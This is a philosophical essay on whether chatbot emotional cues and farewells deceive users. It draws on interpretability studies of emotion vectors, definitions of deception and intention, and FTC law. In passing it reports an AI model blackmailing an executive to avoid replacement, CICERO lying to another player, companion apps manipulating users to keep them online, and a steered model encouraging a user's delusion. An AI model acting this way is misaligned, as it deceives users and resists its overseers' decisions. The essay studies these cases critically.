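Their idea of truth as successful coordination fits "Oh no" fairly well. The user learns that the chatbot has treated her news as bad, she goes on with her story, and the next reply fits. "Leaving so soon?" is a harder case because it may coordinate her behavior with the company's interest in keeping her online. Applying the idea therefore requires deciding whose purposes count toward success. Danaher notes that even on this view some cues remain deceptive, such as those that conceal ulterior motives or are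 clearly false.

### The argument from behavior

Danaher reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, which he calls ethical behaviorism. He accepts that a claim about a robot's feelings can be correct or incorrect. His theory concerns the evidence for such claims, and its argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Each person knows feelings directly only in her own case.
2. She therefore has to judge other people's feelings from their behavior. A woman can't inspect her partner's love, but she can notice whether what he does matches what he says.
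3. Other evidence, such as what a being is made of or whether it has a brain, doesn't override behavior that is consistent and complete.
4. The same standard should apply to machines, and when people are unsure which beings deserve moral concern, they should include too many rather than too few.
5. So if a robot consistently and completely behaves as if it had a feeling, people are warranted in believing that it does.
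6. A signal that people are warranted in accepting doesn't violate their expectations, so it isn't deceptive merely because a robot produced it.

For the third step, Danaher cites people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else. Nobody doubts that their feelings are real. He then asks readers to imagine someone with no brain tissue at all who still acted like an ordinary adult, and he thinks it would be hard to justify dismissing that person's feelings.

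The words "consistent" and "complete" are important here. Eyes painted on a robot are not good evidence that it can see. An observer should check whether its gaze follows her and whether it can describe her clothes. A robot that shows affection but does only some of what a friend would do may have a less developed form of affection. One that shows affection but at other times acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. Danaher says that its behavior is enough to reveal this, without proof that an inner state is missing.

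Many chatbots do badly by this standard. Developers have trained some models to say that they are AIs and don't feel anything. If a chatbot writes "Oh no" but denies feeling anything when the user asks, its behavior is inconsistent, and Danaher's own test gives the user little reason to believe it is dismayed.

The sixth step is also open to doubt, because a warranted belief can be false. The trick on Kant's thief worked because he had good evidence that the householder was leaving. Danaher could reply that more observation would have exposed the householder, who never went to the station, whereas no further test exists for feelings once the behavior is complete. This reply is plausible for people, but for machines it depends on whether anyone can learn something relevant by examining their internal workings.

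### Whether behavior can expose a false signal

Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that Danaher's theory makes superficial state deception impossible to identify. To judge whether a robot's affection is consistent and complete, an observer has to compare it with the affection of someone whose feelings she accepts as real. She must first decide which behaviors matter and how similar they have to be, and she can't decide this from behavior alone.

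Musiał illustrates this with a couple. B treats A with every sign of love that their culture recognizes, and lie detectors and brain scans confirm it, but B won't marry A, so A concludes that the signs are deceptive. In another version, B does marry A and then becomes much less attentive, yet A thinks the love is real. In a third, A breaks up with B over the refusal. B then treats a new partner, C, exactly the same way and again refuses to marry, but C is satisfied that the love is real. A and C draw opposite conclusions from the same behavior because they explain the refusal to marry differently.

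Musiał adds that very different behavior can express the same state. People in different cultures show love in different ways, animals differ even more, and a robot in love might resemble none of them. He therefore proposes that people compare the best explanations of behavior, using all the relevant evidence, which can include the designer's intentions and how the machine works. If the best explanation of a robot's behavior is roughly equivalent to the best explanation of behavior that people accept as genuine, they must either accept the robot's behavior as genuine too or reconsider whether the other behavior is.

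*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (Smids, 2020) had earlier made a similar point about moral status, the original subject of ethical behaviorism. Smids argued that the theory is strongest when used to infer the best explanation of a robot's behavior, but that this inference can't rely on behavior alone. Musiał recounts that Danaher replied in 2021 by allowing such inferences alongside comparisons of behavior. In the same reply, Danaher conceded to another critic, Sven Nyholm, that what goes on inside a robot matters, but maintained that behavior is ultimately the only evidence of it.

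These replies came before Musiał's paper, but they suggest an answer to it. All evidence needs interpretation, including fingerprints, yet fingerprints are still the best evidence of who was in a room. Musiał shows that the theory is incomplete, since it lacks a method for interpreting behavior, but not that it can never detect a false signal. His own principle has a similar gap, because it allows whatever interpretation a person finds most plausible, so A and C could both apply it and still disagree about B.

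His proposal is still useful for the chatbot. The best explanation of a friend's "Oh no" is usually that the news dismayed him. To explain a chatbot's "Oh no" in the same way, we need to know what produces the words now. The model learned from the writing of people, who often write "Oh no" when they hear bad news, but that only explains how it acquired the habit. Evolution and upbringing similarly explain how people came to feel dismay, without making their dismay any less real.

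### Looking inside a model

Researchers can now investigate this to some extent. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as they pass through the layers of its network. A pattern in these numbers, called a direction or vector, can correspond to a concept. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector is active. They can also add it to the activations to see how the output changes, which is called steering.

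Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in this way in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They obtained a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations for its stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions.

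The vectors responded to a message's meaning, not just its wording. When a user said she had taken Tylenol and felt great, raising only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active. The vectors' activity just before a reply also predicted the reply's emotional content, with a correlation of 0.87.

The vectors also influenced behavior. In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

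In one example, the model was working on a computer task that required giving a user new permissions. When it found that the user's account didn't exist, it wrote "Oh no!", the words at issue here, and the "panicked" vector was active. Nobody had told it a sad story, so it wasn't consoling anyone. This is some evidence that a model's "Oh no" can reflect more than politeness, although one example doesn't show that the vector caused the words.

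One reason not to call this dismay is that the same vectors are active when the model writes about the user or a character in a novel, so they don't belong to the chatbot in particular. A novelist who writes "Oh no" for a character has to think of dismay but needn't feel it. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that this comparison doesn't justify dismissing the vectors, because a chatbot acts by playing a character, so whatever drives the character drives the chatbot's behavior.

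Sofroniew and colleagues also found no sign of an emotion that stays active throughout a conversation. The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, though the model can look back at earlier text and activate the emotion again. In one test, the "loving" vector rose before replies to all eight messages, including one from a user who had been fired and another from a user who had to write a boring sales report. A rise that occurs before almost every reply is weak evidence of how the model has taken a particular person's news. The researchers call what they found "functional emotions" and say explicitly that the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

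Two psychologists think even this term goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation and reorganizing how a person responds to it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They find partial evidence of the first function in Claude and none of the second. They would accept that a model had emotions, even without a body or conscious feeling, if its emotional states produced lasting changes in several parts of its processing.

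One of the Anthropic experiments comes close to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Users wrote that their marriage had been going either well or badly, and then described an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers represented the party differently in the two cases, so the earlier news affected how it processed what came next. They would probably answer that any context does this, emotional or not.

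Another criticism is that emotions can be decoded from text without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the work with simple word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. These also identified which emotion a passage expressed, even after every text that named the emotion or used a synonym was removed. A story about a desperate man contains many words that tend to occur near "desperate". Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more than which words go together. The steering experiments are stronger evidence, because they show that the emotion vectors affect what the model does.

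### Asking the model

A user who wonders about "Oh no" might ask the chatbot whether it was really upset. Researchers have used *concept injection* to test how far such answers can be trusted. They add the vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models sometimes notice and name the concept, but not consistently. The production models in Lindsey's study raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one model that reported an "overly intense, high-volume" concept after receiving the concept of writing in capital letters. The survey calls the overall evidence that models have special access to their own states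 mixed.

In the most relevant experiment, Ferrara (2026, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*) took a vector that earlier researchers had derived from descriptions of pain, added it to three open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, and then asked them what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials with an added vector. Yet a simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish the pain vector from a sadness vector almost without error. The pain vector also changed the model's behavior. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs at least 80 percent of the time under the pain vector and at most 29 percent under the sadness vector.

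A chatbot's denial that it feels anything is therefore weak evidence that it feels nothing. This weakens the earlier point that the denial makes its "Oh no" inconsistent, since a trained denial may be less reliable than the "Oh no". Ferrara's result is also limited, because the models are small and date from 2024, and "pain" is only a label for the vector. In a separate test, the vector made the models' text more self-critical, with words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never led them to mention physical pain.

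An affirmative answer isn't reliable either. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models that rated their own emotions on a numerical scale. The ratings carried information about the models' internal states, but mostly about those states after the question had changed them. A chatbot that says "Yes, I was upset" may be describing a state that the question produced.

Unlike these answers, "Oh no" is an expression and not a report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four criteria for a genuine report of an inner state. The report must be accurate, the state must cause it, the causal route must stay inside the model and not pass through text it has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own before putting it into words. "I'm sad you're leaving" would have to meet all four to count as introspection. "Oh no" needn't meet all four, since people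 can cry out in dismay without first noticing that they are dismayed. It would be enough if a state like dismay produced the words.

An experimenter could test whether "Oh no" reflects an internal state by suppressing the vectors for dismay and panic while a model reads bad news, then checking whether it still writes the words. If it did, the words would be a stock phrase, and a user who took them as a sign of such a state would be wrong. If it stopped, the words would be a sign of something that plays part of the role dismay plays in people. Neither result would show whether the model feels anything. The second result also wouldn't show that the state outlasts the message, though a user who reads "Oh no" probably imagines someone who will still be troubled an hour later.

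### Claims that can be checked

Relational cues also convey things unrelated to feeling. Someone with access to the system can often check whether these are true without knowing which theory of emotion is correct.

Some cues suggest lasting memory. "How is your sister?" implies that the chatbot has kept what the user told it, and "I'll remember that" is an explicit claim that it will. Some products store such remarks and others don't. In one of the Anthropic experiments, Claude told a user that it doesn't retain memories between conversations. A chatbot without storage conveys something false if its goodbye suggests that it will know the user next time. A casual tone may also hide a capacity the system has, by suggesting that nobody is keeping a record when the company is.

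Whether an AI paid attention between chats is just as easy to check. A friend who asks on Friday about Tuesday's job interview has probably thought about it in the meantime. A language model computes only when a program gives it input, so it normally processed nothing about the interview on Wednesday or Thursday. A company could have the model review old conversations overnight, but computer logs would record whether it did. If the logs record no such processing, "I've been thinking about you" is false, and a warm "So, how did it go?" may leave the same false impression without stating it.

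Loyalty is harder to test, but researchers can still observe what a chatbot does when the user's interests conflict with the company's. A friend's concern suggests that he would tell you to go to bed if you needed sleep. Researchers could have a simulated user mention an early start the next morning and then say goodbye, and record whether the chatbot lets her go. They could also read the company's instructions to the model. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited would often have failed such a test, since several of them tried to keep the user talking in a large share of their replies to a goodbye. A chatbot that does this is a false friend in Danaher's sense, and researchers can recognize it without knowing whether it has feelings.

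Even if a chatbot's warmth is genuine, a user who infers from it that the chatbot will look after her interests can be wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who believed that his paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint them. Normally the model pushed back politely and suggested ways to test the belief. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, it told him that his art "connects past, present and future" and called it a gift. The warm tone matched the model's internal state, so it was honest in that limited sense, but the reply encouraged a delusion.

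### What people call deceptive

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each of 498 participants read one short story about a robot. They rated how much they approved of the robot's behavior (−100 to 100) and how deceptive it was (0 to 100), and said whether it was deceptive at all.

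| Kind of deception | What the robot did | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Told a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband would be home soon | 23 | 62 | 55% |
| Superficial state | Complained that it would be sore after helping to carry a couch | −39 | 60 | 55% |
| Hidden state | Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a rented house | −75 | 78 | 73% |

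People judged the secret filming most harshly, which agrees with Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the most serious kind. They found the lie to the patient and the complaint about soreness similarly deceptive but approved only of the lie, which many justified as a way to prevent harm or spare her feelings. The most common justification for the complaint was that the robot was trying to bond with its coworkers.

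Twenty-three percent of people were unsure about the complaint, almost the same as for the other stories. Rosero and colleagues had expected more, because ethicists disagree about superficial states. But the story removed the main point of disagreement by stating that the robot could not have feelings. Turkle and Danaher disagree about whether anyone can know that. The result shows that most people will call a display of feeling deceptive once they know it is false, though 22 percent said it was not deceptive.

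The study also provides little evidence about form alone, because the robot said "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow", which is a false statement if it can't feel. The complaint led a coworker to take pity on the robot and ask another employee to carry the couch, and some of the disapproval may have been about that. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so any difference between the ratings could be due to other details of the stories.

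Participants also said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. About three-quarters of those who read about the couch named nobody else, while 21 people mentioned the programmer or creator and 17 named Anita or other coworkers. Of the 161 people who read about the secret filming, only 32 thought the robot was the sole deceiver, while 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 the programmer or creator. The owner of a rented house has an obvious use for a recording of the guests, but nobody in the couch story clearly gains from a robot's complaint about being sore. If that explains the difference, people who learn that a company profits when users stay online may be more willing to blame the company for "Leaving so soon?" than for "Oh no".

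## Whether there can be deception without an intention to deceive

Suppose a chatbot's farewells lead a user to believe that it would miss her, when it wouldn't. On the traditional definition, this is deception only if someone intended her to believe it, and it is disputed whether a language model can intend anything. Someone who still wants to call the farewells deceptive can attribute the intention to the company that runs the chatbot, argue that the model has something close enough to an intention, or define deception in a way that doesn't require one.

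### The company's intention

In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian sends Roxane letters that Cyrano wrote, and she falls in love with their author. Christian deceives her by passing the letters off as his own to win her. So a person can deceive with words he didn't compose, and a company could do the same with a model's words. Danaher sees nothing suspect in saying that a robot has a goal, since even the simplest algorithm has an output that it "aims" to produce. But the important question is whose motives the words serve, or as he puts it, "whose goals are these, really?"

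Two designers can build similar features with different motives. Nora adds typing dots to a chatbot whose replies are ready at once, because she wants users to think that it is composing an answer as a person would. She knows this is false, so if users believe it, she meets the traditional definition of deception. Omar uses a tool that shows different farewells to different users and keeps the one that brings the most people back to the app, which is "Leaving so soon?" He is trying to increase return visits, not to create a false belief, and may never have read that farewell.

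Omar's case is realistic. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, cites a description of tools that run such comparisons and automatically adopt the winner, even if it is a dark pattern (a design that steers users into making choices or forming beliefs they otherwise wouldn't). Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a political campaign that has a language model write a personal message to each voter. Some messages may mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it.

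Omar's defense gets weaker if he learns why the farewell works. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't directly intend to destroy the car, because he would get the money even if it survived. In law, a broader notion called indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain. Suppose interviews show Omar that users come back because they think the chatbot missed them, and he keeps the farewell for that reason. Their false belief is now his means of getting what he wants, rather than a side effect like the loss of Alice's car. People who intend an end also intend the steps they take to reach it, so Omar intends the false belief.

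This answer therefore covers Nora, and Omar once he knows how the farewell works. It doesn't cover a company that never finds out, or a farewell that the model picked up in training without anyone designing it.

### A formal test of intention

Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that could apply to the model itself. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow.

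The formal version uses a causal diagram with three kinds of variable: chance events, the agent's decision, and the agent's utility, which measures how well things turn out for it. A policy is a rule for making the decision. The agent follows policy π and intends an outcome if, for some alternative policy π′,

expected utility under π ≤ expected utility under π′, with the outcome held at what π would have caused.

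An agent may have several reasons for acting, so the test can hold a set of outcomes fixed, including the one in question. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects. The definition also applies the test only to circumstances in which the outcome gave the agent a reason to act. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation program that maximizes watching time. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the program benefits but didn't intend this, because she would have "watched" whatever it recommended.

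The same test applies to a farewell. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking by rewarding it whenever a user stays. Ten percent stay after a friendly farewell, and 40 percent stay after "Leaving so soon?" Now suppose users believed just as strongly after the friendly farewell as after the question that the chatbot would miss them. If that belief is what keeps people, 40 percent would stay after the friendly farewell too, and the chatbot intended the belief. If people stay out of politeness, only 10 percent would still stay after the friendly farewell, and the chatbot intended them to stay but didn't intend them to believe anything false.

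Ward and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Tarsney summarizes, define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't believe to be true. They express this definition in structural causal games, which extend causal diagrams to several agents. A chatbot that keeps users talking through politeness alone wouldn't meet the definition, even if some of them happened to form a false belief. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which people stayed to say goodbye properly but showed little guilt, looks more like this case.

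An observer usually can't inspect a model's utility or its picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral test. The observer guarantees the outcome the system may intend and watches whether it acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, a 2023 model. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to chew one unless he was allergic. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an ambulance. In another trial, they instructed it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user suggested an apple instead.

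The test can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject. Telling a model that an outcome is already assured can change its behavior for reasons unrelated to whether it intended that outcome. The same problem would affect a test of a chatbot's farewell in which the user says, "I already know you'll miss me."

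### Beliefs and aims in a model

The traditional definition also requires the deceiver to know or believe that the induced belief is false. One defense of attributing beliefs to AI systems comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, apply this view to CICERO, Meta's program for playing the strategy game *Diplomacy*. After CICERO was down for ten minutes, another player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues explain the reply by attributing to CICERO the goal of winning the game through other players' trust. On many functionalist theories, the usefulness of such explanations is evidence that the system really has beliefs and goals.

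Thormann's work in progress, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, describes two similar defenses from 2025. Goldstein and Lederman, and Cappelen and Dever, argue that beliefs and desires explain a language model's behavior better than a description of its calculations does. Critics reply that the behavior is too unstable to be explained this way, or that a model merely repeats patterns in text.

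Thormann tries to avoid the dispute by setting a weaker requirement. He defines generalized beliefs and desires, or "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", as states whose joint function is to cause behavior that would bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs were true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either can change the behavior. A thermostat has both in a very limited form, because its temperature reading and target setting vary separately. An animal's alarm call may not qualify if it always produces the same flight from the same danger.

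On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes a false belief that it g-believes to be false, and does so because it g-desires that person to have the belief and g-believes that its behavior will produce it. By this standard, a chatbot that answers every goodbye with "Leaving so soon?" is probably not a strategic deceiver, because its reply is more like the alarm call. There would be more reason to suspect deception if the chatbot asked this only of users who were inclined to think it lonely and used other tactics on everyone else.

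Another objection to attributing beliefs to models is that they only play roles. A model can write as a professor or a sports fan without holding the opinions of either. Park and colleagues reply that this makes little difference, because a system can learn to play a deceptive role, which also causes harm. The reply works for CICERO, which played someone who lies to win. It works less well for a companion app, whose character is usually affectionate and sincere. Within the story, the character really would miss the user, so the role isn't deceptive. If anyone is deceiving the user, it is the company that presents the character as more than a character.

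### Definitions that leave intention out

The remaining answer is that deception does not require an intention. Tarsney cites Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 work as a departure from the traditional view. Chisholm and Feehan allowed that a person can deceive someone by inadvertently contributing to a false belief. Most philosophers who write on the definition of deception disagree, and would say that the person has misled someone by mistake.

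Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, side with the minority. They argue that the disagreement looks different from the point of view of the person deceived. Some people with dementia who receive a baby doll as therapy come to believe that it is a real baby and give up their beds so that it can sleep well, though the toymaker did not intend this. They say the same of Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. The ethicists Sorell and Draper had denied that Paro deceives anyone, because it can comfort people without anyone intentionally making them believe it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey answer that some people get the illusion that it has feelings or thoughts, whatever its makers intended.

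Their argument shows that false beliefs can arise without an intention to deceive, which nobody denies. Whether to call the result "deception" is partly a choice about words. But if causing a false belief is enough, the white wall under a red lamp again counts as a deceiver, so most proposals for AI replace intention with another condition.

Biologists faced the same problem earlier, because animals deceive without forming plans. The viceroy butterfly, for example, has the markings of the inedible monarch, so birds avoid it. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition from research on such signals. An AI system deceives a person when:

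1. she registers something, Y, from the system, which may be the absence of a signal;
2. she responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X isn't true.

The system benefits if the person's response helps it meet the objective it was trained on, for instance by increasing its reward. Kenton and colleagues also consider defining benefit by the objective inferred from the system's behavior outside training. Requiring a benefit distinguishes deception from mistakes, in which the system sends an untrue signal but gains nothing from it.

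Let Y be "Leaving so soon?" and X be that someone would miss the user. The user responds by staying, which is appropriate if X is true. If X is false, the question is deceptive when it comes from a model that was rewarded in training for long conversations, but an error when it comes from a model that wasn't. The definition fits typing dots less well, because they are usually part of the app rather than something the model learned to produce. The dots might benefit the company, but then the company is the signaler.

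The philosopher Brian Skyrms adds that the signal must leave the receiver worse off. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) discusses his definition in connection with expressions of emotion and notes that even animals incapable of complex intentions can satisfy it. An "Oh no" that comforts a user without harming her wouldn't be deceptive by this definition. Kenton and colleagues don't require harm and would count even white lies as deception, because they think people should know when an AI's statements are untrue.

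Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Such outcomes include winning a game, pleasing users and imitating human text. The requirement of an outcome other than the truth is easy to satisfy, since developers train nearly every chatbot partly to please people. An "Oh no" that a model learned because raters liked it would count as deceptive if it regularly led users to false beliefs and those beliefs helped to please them. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), uses a narrower definition that requires the outcome to benefit the system itself.

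### Semi-ideal conditions

All these definitions require someone to judge that the user's belief is false, which is difficult when the belief is about whether a machine cares. Tarsney avoids this problem by defining a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

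The conditions are only semi-ideal because the user doesn't have to reason well or draw the right conclusion. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to approximate these conditions with real people, and he wants to keep an AI's developers from deciding what everyone ought to believe. If deception meant leading people away from what the evidence supports, a system that hid evidence about a vaccine's side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe wouldn't count as deceptive.

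Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.2 probability that an AI cares about her beyond their chat. The AI's farewell, "Leaving so soon?", raises this to 0.6. Whether the farewell was deceptive depends on what probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

| Credence under semi-ideal conditions | Distance from 0.2 (before) | Distance from 0.6 (after) | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
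| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No, but only just |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |

Any value below 0.4 makes the farewell deceptive. For more complicated questions, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using that divergence here would lower the cutoff to about 0.39.

The calculation doesn't require knowing whether the chatbot cares. Turkle and Danaher could disagree about that and still agree that the farewell moved this user away from her own considered view. But the result varies from person to person. Another user might read the same research, settle on 0.7, and not be deceived by the same words. Since the definition concerns what a statement *tends* to do, an evaluator would have to decide whose reactions to combine.

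The restriction to public information causes another problem. Suppose a company's unpublished instructions tell the model to act hurt whenever a user leaves. A user in semi-ideal conditions wouldn't see these instructions, so she might endorse a higher credence than she would if she knew everything. By keeping its methods secret, a company could make its chatbot look less deceptive by this standard.

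Tarsney uses "statement" for linguistic output of any length, so his definition covers "Oh no", questions and whole conversations, none of which need be an assertion. It doesn't cover pauses, typing dots, profile photographs or screen layout, because these aren't linguistic output. But the reasoning behind the definition seems to apply to them too, since a pause can raise a user's credence as much as a sentence can. Tarsney himself thinks that much of his discussion also applies to systems that generate images or video. Replacing "statement" with "signal" would bring in timing and layout, but also every color and font that nudges a belief in the wrong direction.

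### Honest mistakes and jokes

Definitions that look only at effects may count too many statements as deceptive. Thormann gives the example of Mary, whose phone shows the wrong date. She tells John that it is Tuesday, when it is actually Monday. He laughs at her, so she shows him the phone, which convinces him. Tarsney's definition makes her statement deceptive because it moved John away from what he would have believed with better information, but most people would say that she made a mistake.

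A language model can be in Mary's position. Thormann imagines one that has picked up from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum as evidence. The model is repeating what it learned, but its answer is deceptive by Tarsney's standard. Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not deception in general.

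Kenton and colleagues' benefit condition would excuse some mistakes, but not all. If training rewarded the model whenever users were satisfied, and the link satisfied this user, then the error benefited the model and the condition does not excuse it, though intuitively it is still only an error. The condition can also excuse too much, since a false impression may harm a user just as much when nothing in training rewarded it.

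Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it cares about her, and it replies, accurately, that researchers disagree about whether systems like it have feelings. She takes this as a hesitant yes, and her credence that it cares rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If she would endorse 0.1 after reading the research, and if others tend to react as she did, the accurate answer was deceptive by Tarsney's definition. Tarsney could reasonably reply that the chatbot should have explained itself better, but the word "deceptive" usually suggests a worse fault than poor explanation.

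Jokes raise a similar difficulty. If a chatbot says goodbye with "I'll be counting the microseconds," most users would smile, but one might take it literally. Tarsney's definition wrongly counts the joke as deceptive if the evaluator considers only the user who misread it, but not if the evaluator considers how people generally react, since the joke has no general tendency to mislead. Jokes that rely on a brief false belief, which the punch line corrects, are less of a problem, because a "statement" can be of any length and the evaluator can measure beliefs after the joke is over. Kenton and colleagues call it a notable downside that their separate definition of manipulation, which also requires no intention, covers jokes and plot twists. They suggest that some of these cases might be excluded if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment.

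How serious these objections are depends on the purpose of the definition. Someone who wants to blame Mary needs to know what she believed. Someone deciding whether to release a chatbot has reason to care about the seahorse answer whatever the model "believed", because users end up misinformed either way. Tarsney has the second purpose in mind, and argues that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous regardless of its mental states. But developers also need to distinguish honest mistakes from deception, because better information may be enough to fix an honest mistake, while a model that deceives for an end could find another way to do it.

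### Manipulation that causes false beliefs

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, instead narrows the definition, arguing that even intentionally causing a false belief isn't always deception. In one example, a company makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly think the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In another, a homeowner makes her house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Someone intends the false belief in both cases, but a color or a scent can't be true or false, so Cohen classifies them as manipulation without deception.

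A deceiver gives false information to someone whose judgment is otherwise working normally, while a manipulator impairs the person's judgment without changing the information. Cohen therefore holds that deception requires someone to communicate a falsehood that directly causes a false belief.

He doesn't require the falsehood to be put into words. Kant's suitcase still deceives, because people commonly understand packing to mean "I am about to go on a journey." A true sentence with a false implicature can deceive as well. This makes his distinction useful for sorting a chatbot's cues:

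- Typing dots are like the suitcase if users understand them to mean that someone is composing a reply and nobody is.
- "Leaving so soon?" can deceive if competent users would normally take it to convey that someone would miss them, and this is false.
- A warm voice that reads out accurate train times is like one of Cohen's other examples, an advertisement that sets accurate information to a cheerful tune. If the voice makes a user overrate the service, the company has manipulated her but hasn't deceived her.

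"Oh no" is harder to classify. It conveys dismay by convention, as the suitcase conveys travel, but it may also work like the pine scent, by making the conversation feel pleasant, so it could deceive one user and only manipulate another.

Cohen thinks the distinction matters morally because deceiving someone is wrong unless something justifies it, whereas much manipulation needs no justification, such as smiling to put people at ease or picking a good moment to ask for a favor. People have a duty not to communicate falsehoods, but only sometimes a duty to ensure that others reason well. This view is plausible for a pill, which has to be some color. It is less convincing for a companion app whose makers tested dozens of tones of voice to find the one that most inflates users' trust, because they chose the tone for the mistake it causes.

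Cohen considers an intention necessary for deception, and he describes manipulation as intentional too. But he allows that manipulation can produce false beliefs the manipulator didn't intend. In one example, Paul manipulates Mary's emotions so that she will like him, and she forms false beliefs that were no part of his plan. Similarly, if Omar wants users to come back and they happen to conclude that the chatbot missed them, then on Cohen's account he could be manipulating them without deceiving them.

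If Omar left everything to the testing tool, perhaps nobody planned the manipulation. Klenk's definition would still cover it. He counts influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain its form. The effect can be the function of an automated system, so nobody needs to intend a trick. A farewell that the tool selected because it delays people fits this definition, whether or not anyone believes the chatbot is sad. "You asked me to remind you about the tax form before you go" would also delay the user, but it gives her a reason to stay.

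## How the law treats deceptive design in chatbots

Much consumer law judges a company's conduct by its likely effect on customers, so a company can break it without making a false statement or intending to deceive. Regulators already use this law against dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer users.

Suppose an online shop shows a ten-minute countdown beside a discounted coat. When it reaches zero, the price stays the same and the countdown restarts. The shop never wrote that the discount would end, but many shoppers will think so, and some will buy the coat before comparing prices. The countdown resembles the typing dots that a designer adds to a chatbot for effect, because both imitate a sign that normally tracks something real.

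### The American test for deception

Section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which EPIC (2024), a privacy organization, cited in a complaint about OpenAI, prohibits unfair and deceptive acts in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC explained that it finds deception when three conditions hold:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
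2. The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about a product.

Displaying the clock is a practice, so the shop can't defend itself by saying it wrote nothing false. The FTC judges the overall impression and doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or did. An interpretation can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of consumers share it. When a company aims a practice at children, the FTC considers how an ordinary child would take it.

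In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a mailing was deceptive because of the overall impression it gave, even though its small print was accurate. The defendants had mailed people checks, usually for $3.50, with a form that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back explained that anyone who deposited the check was agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. A chatbot company that relies on a sentence in its terms of service to correct a misleading impression given by its product would have the same problem.

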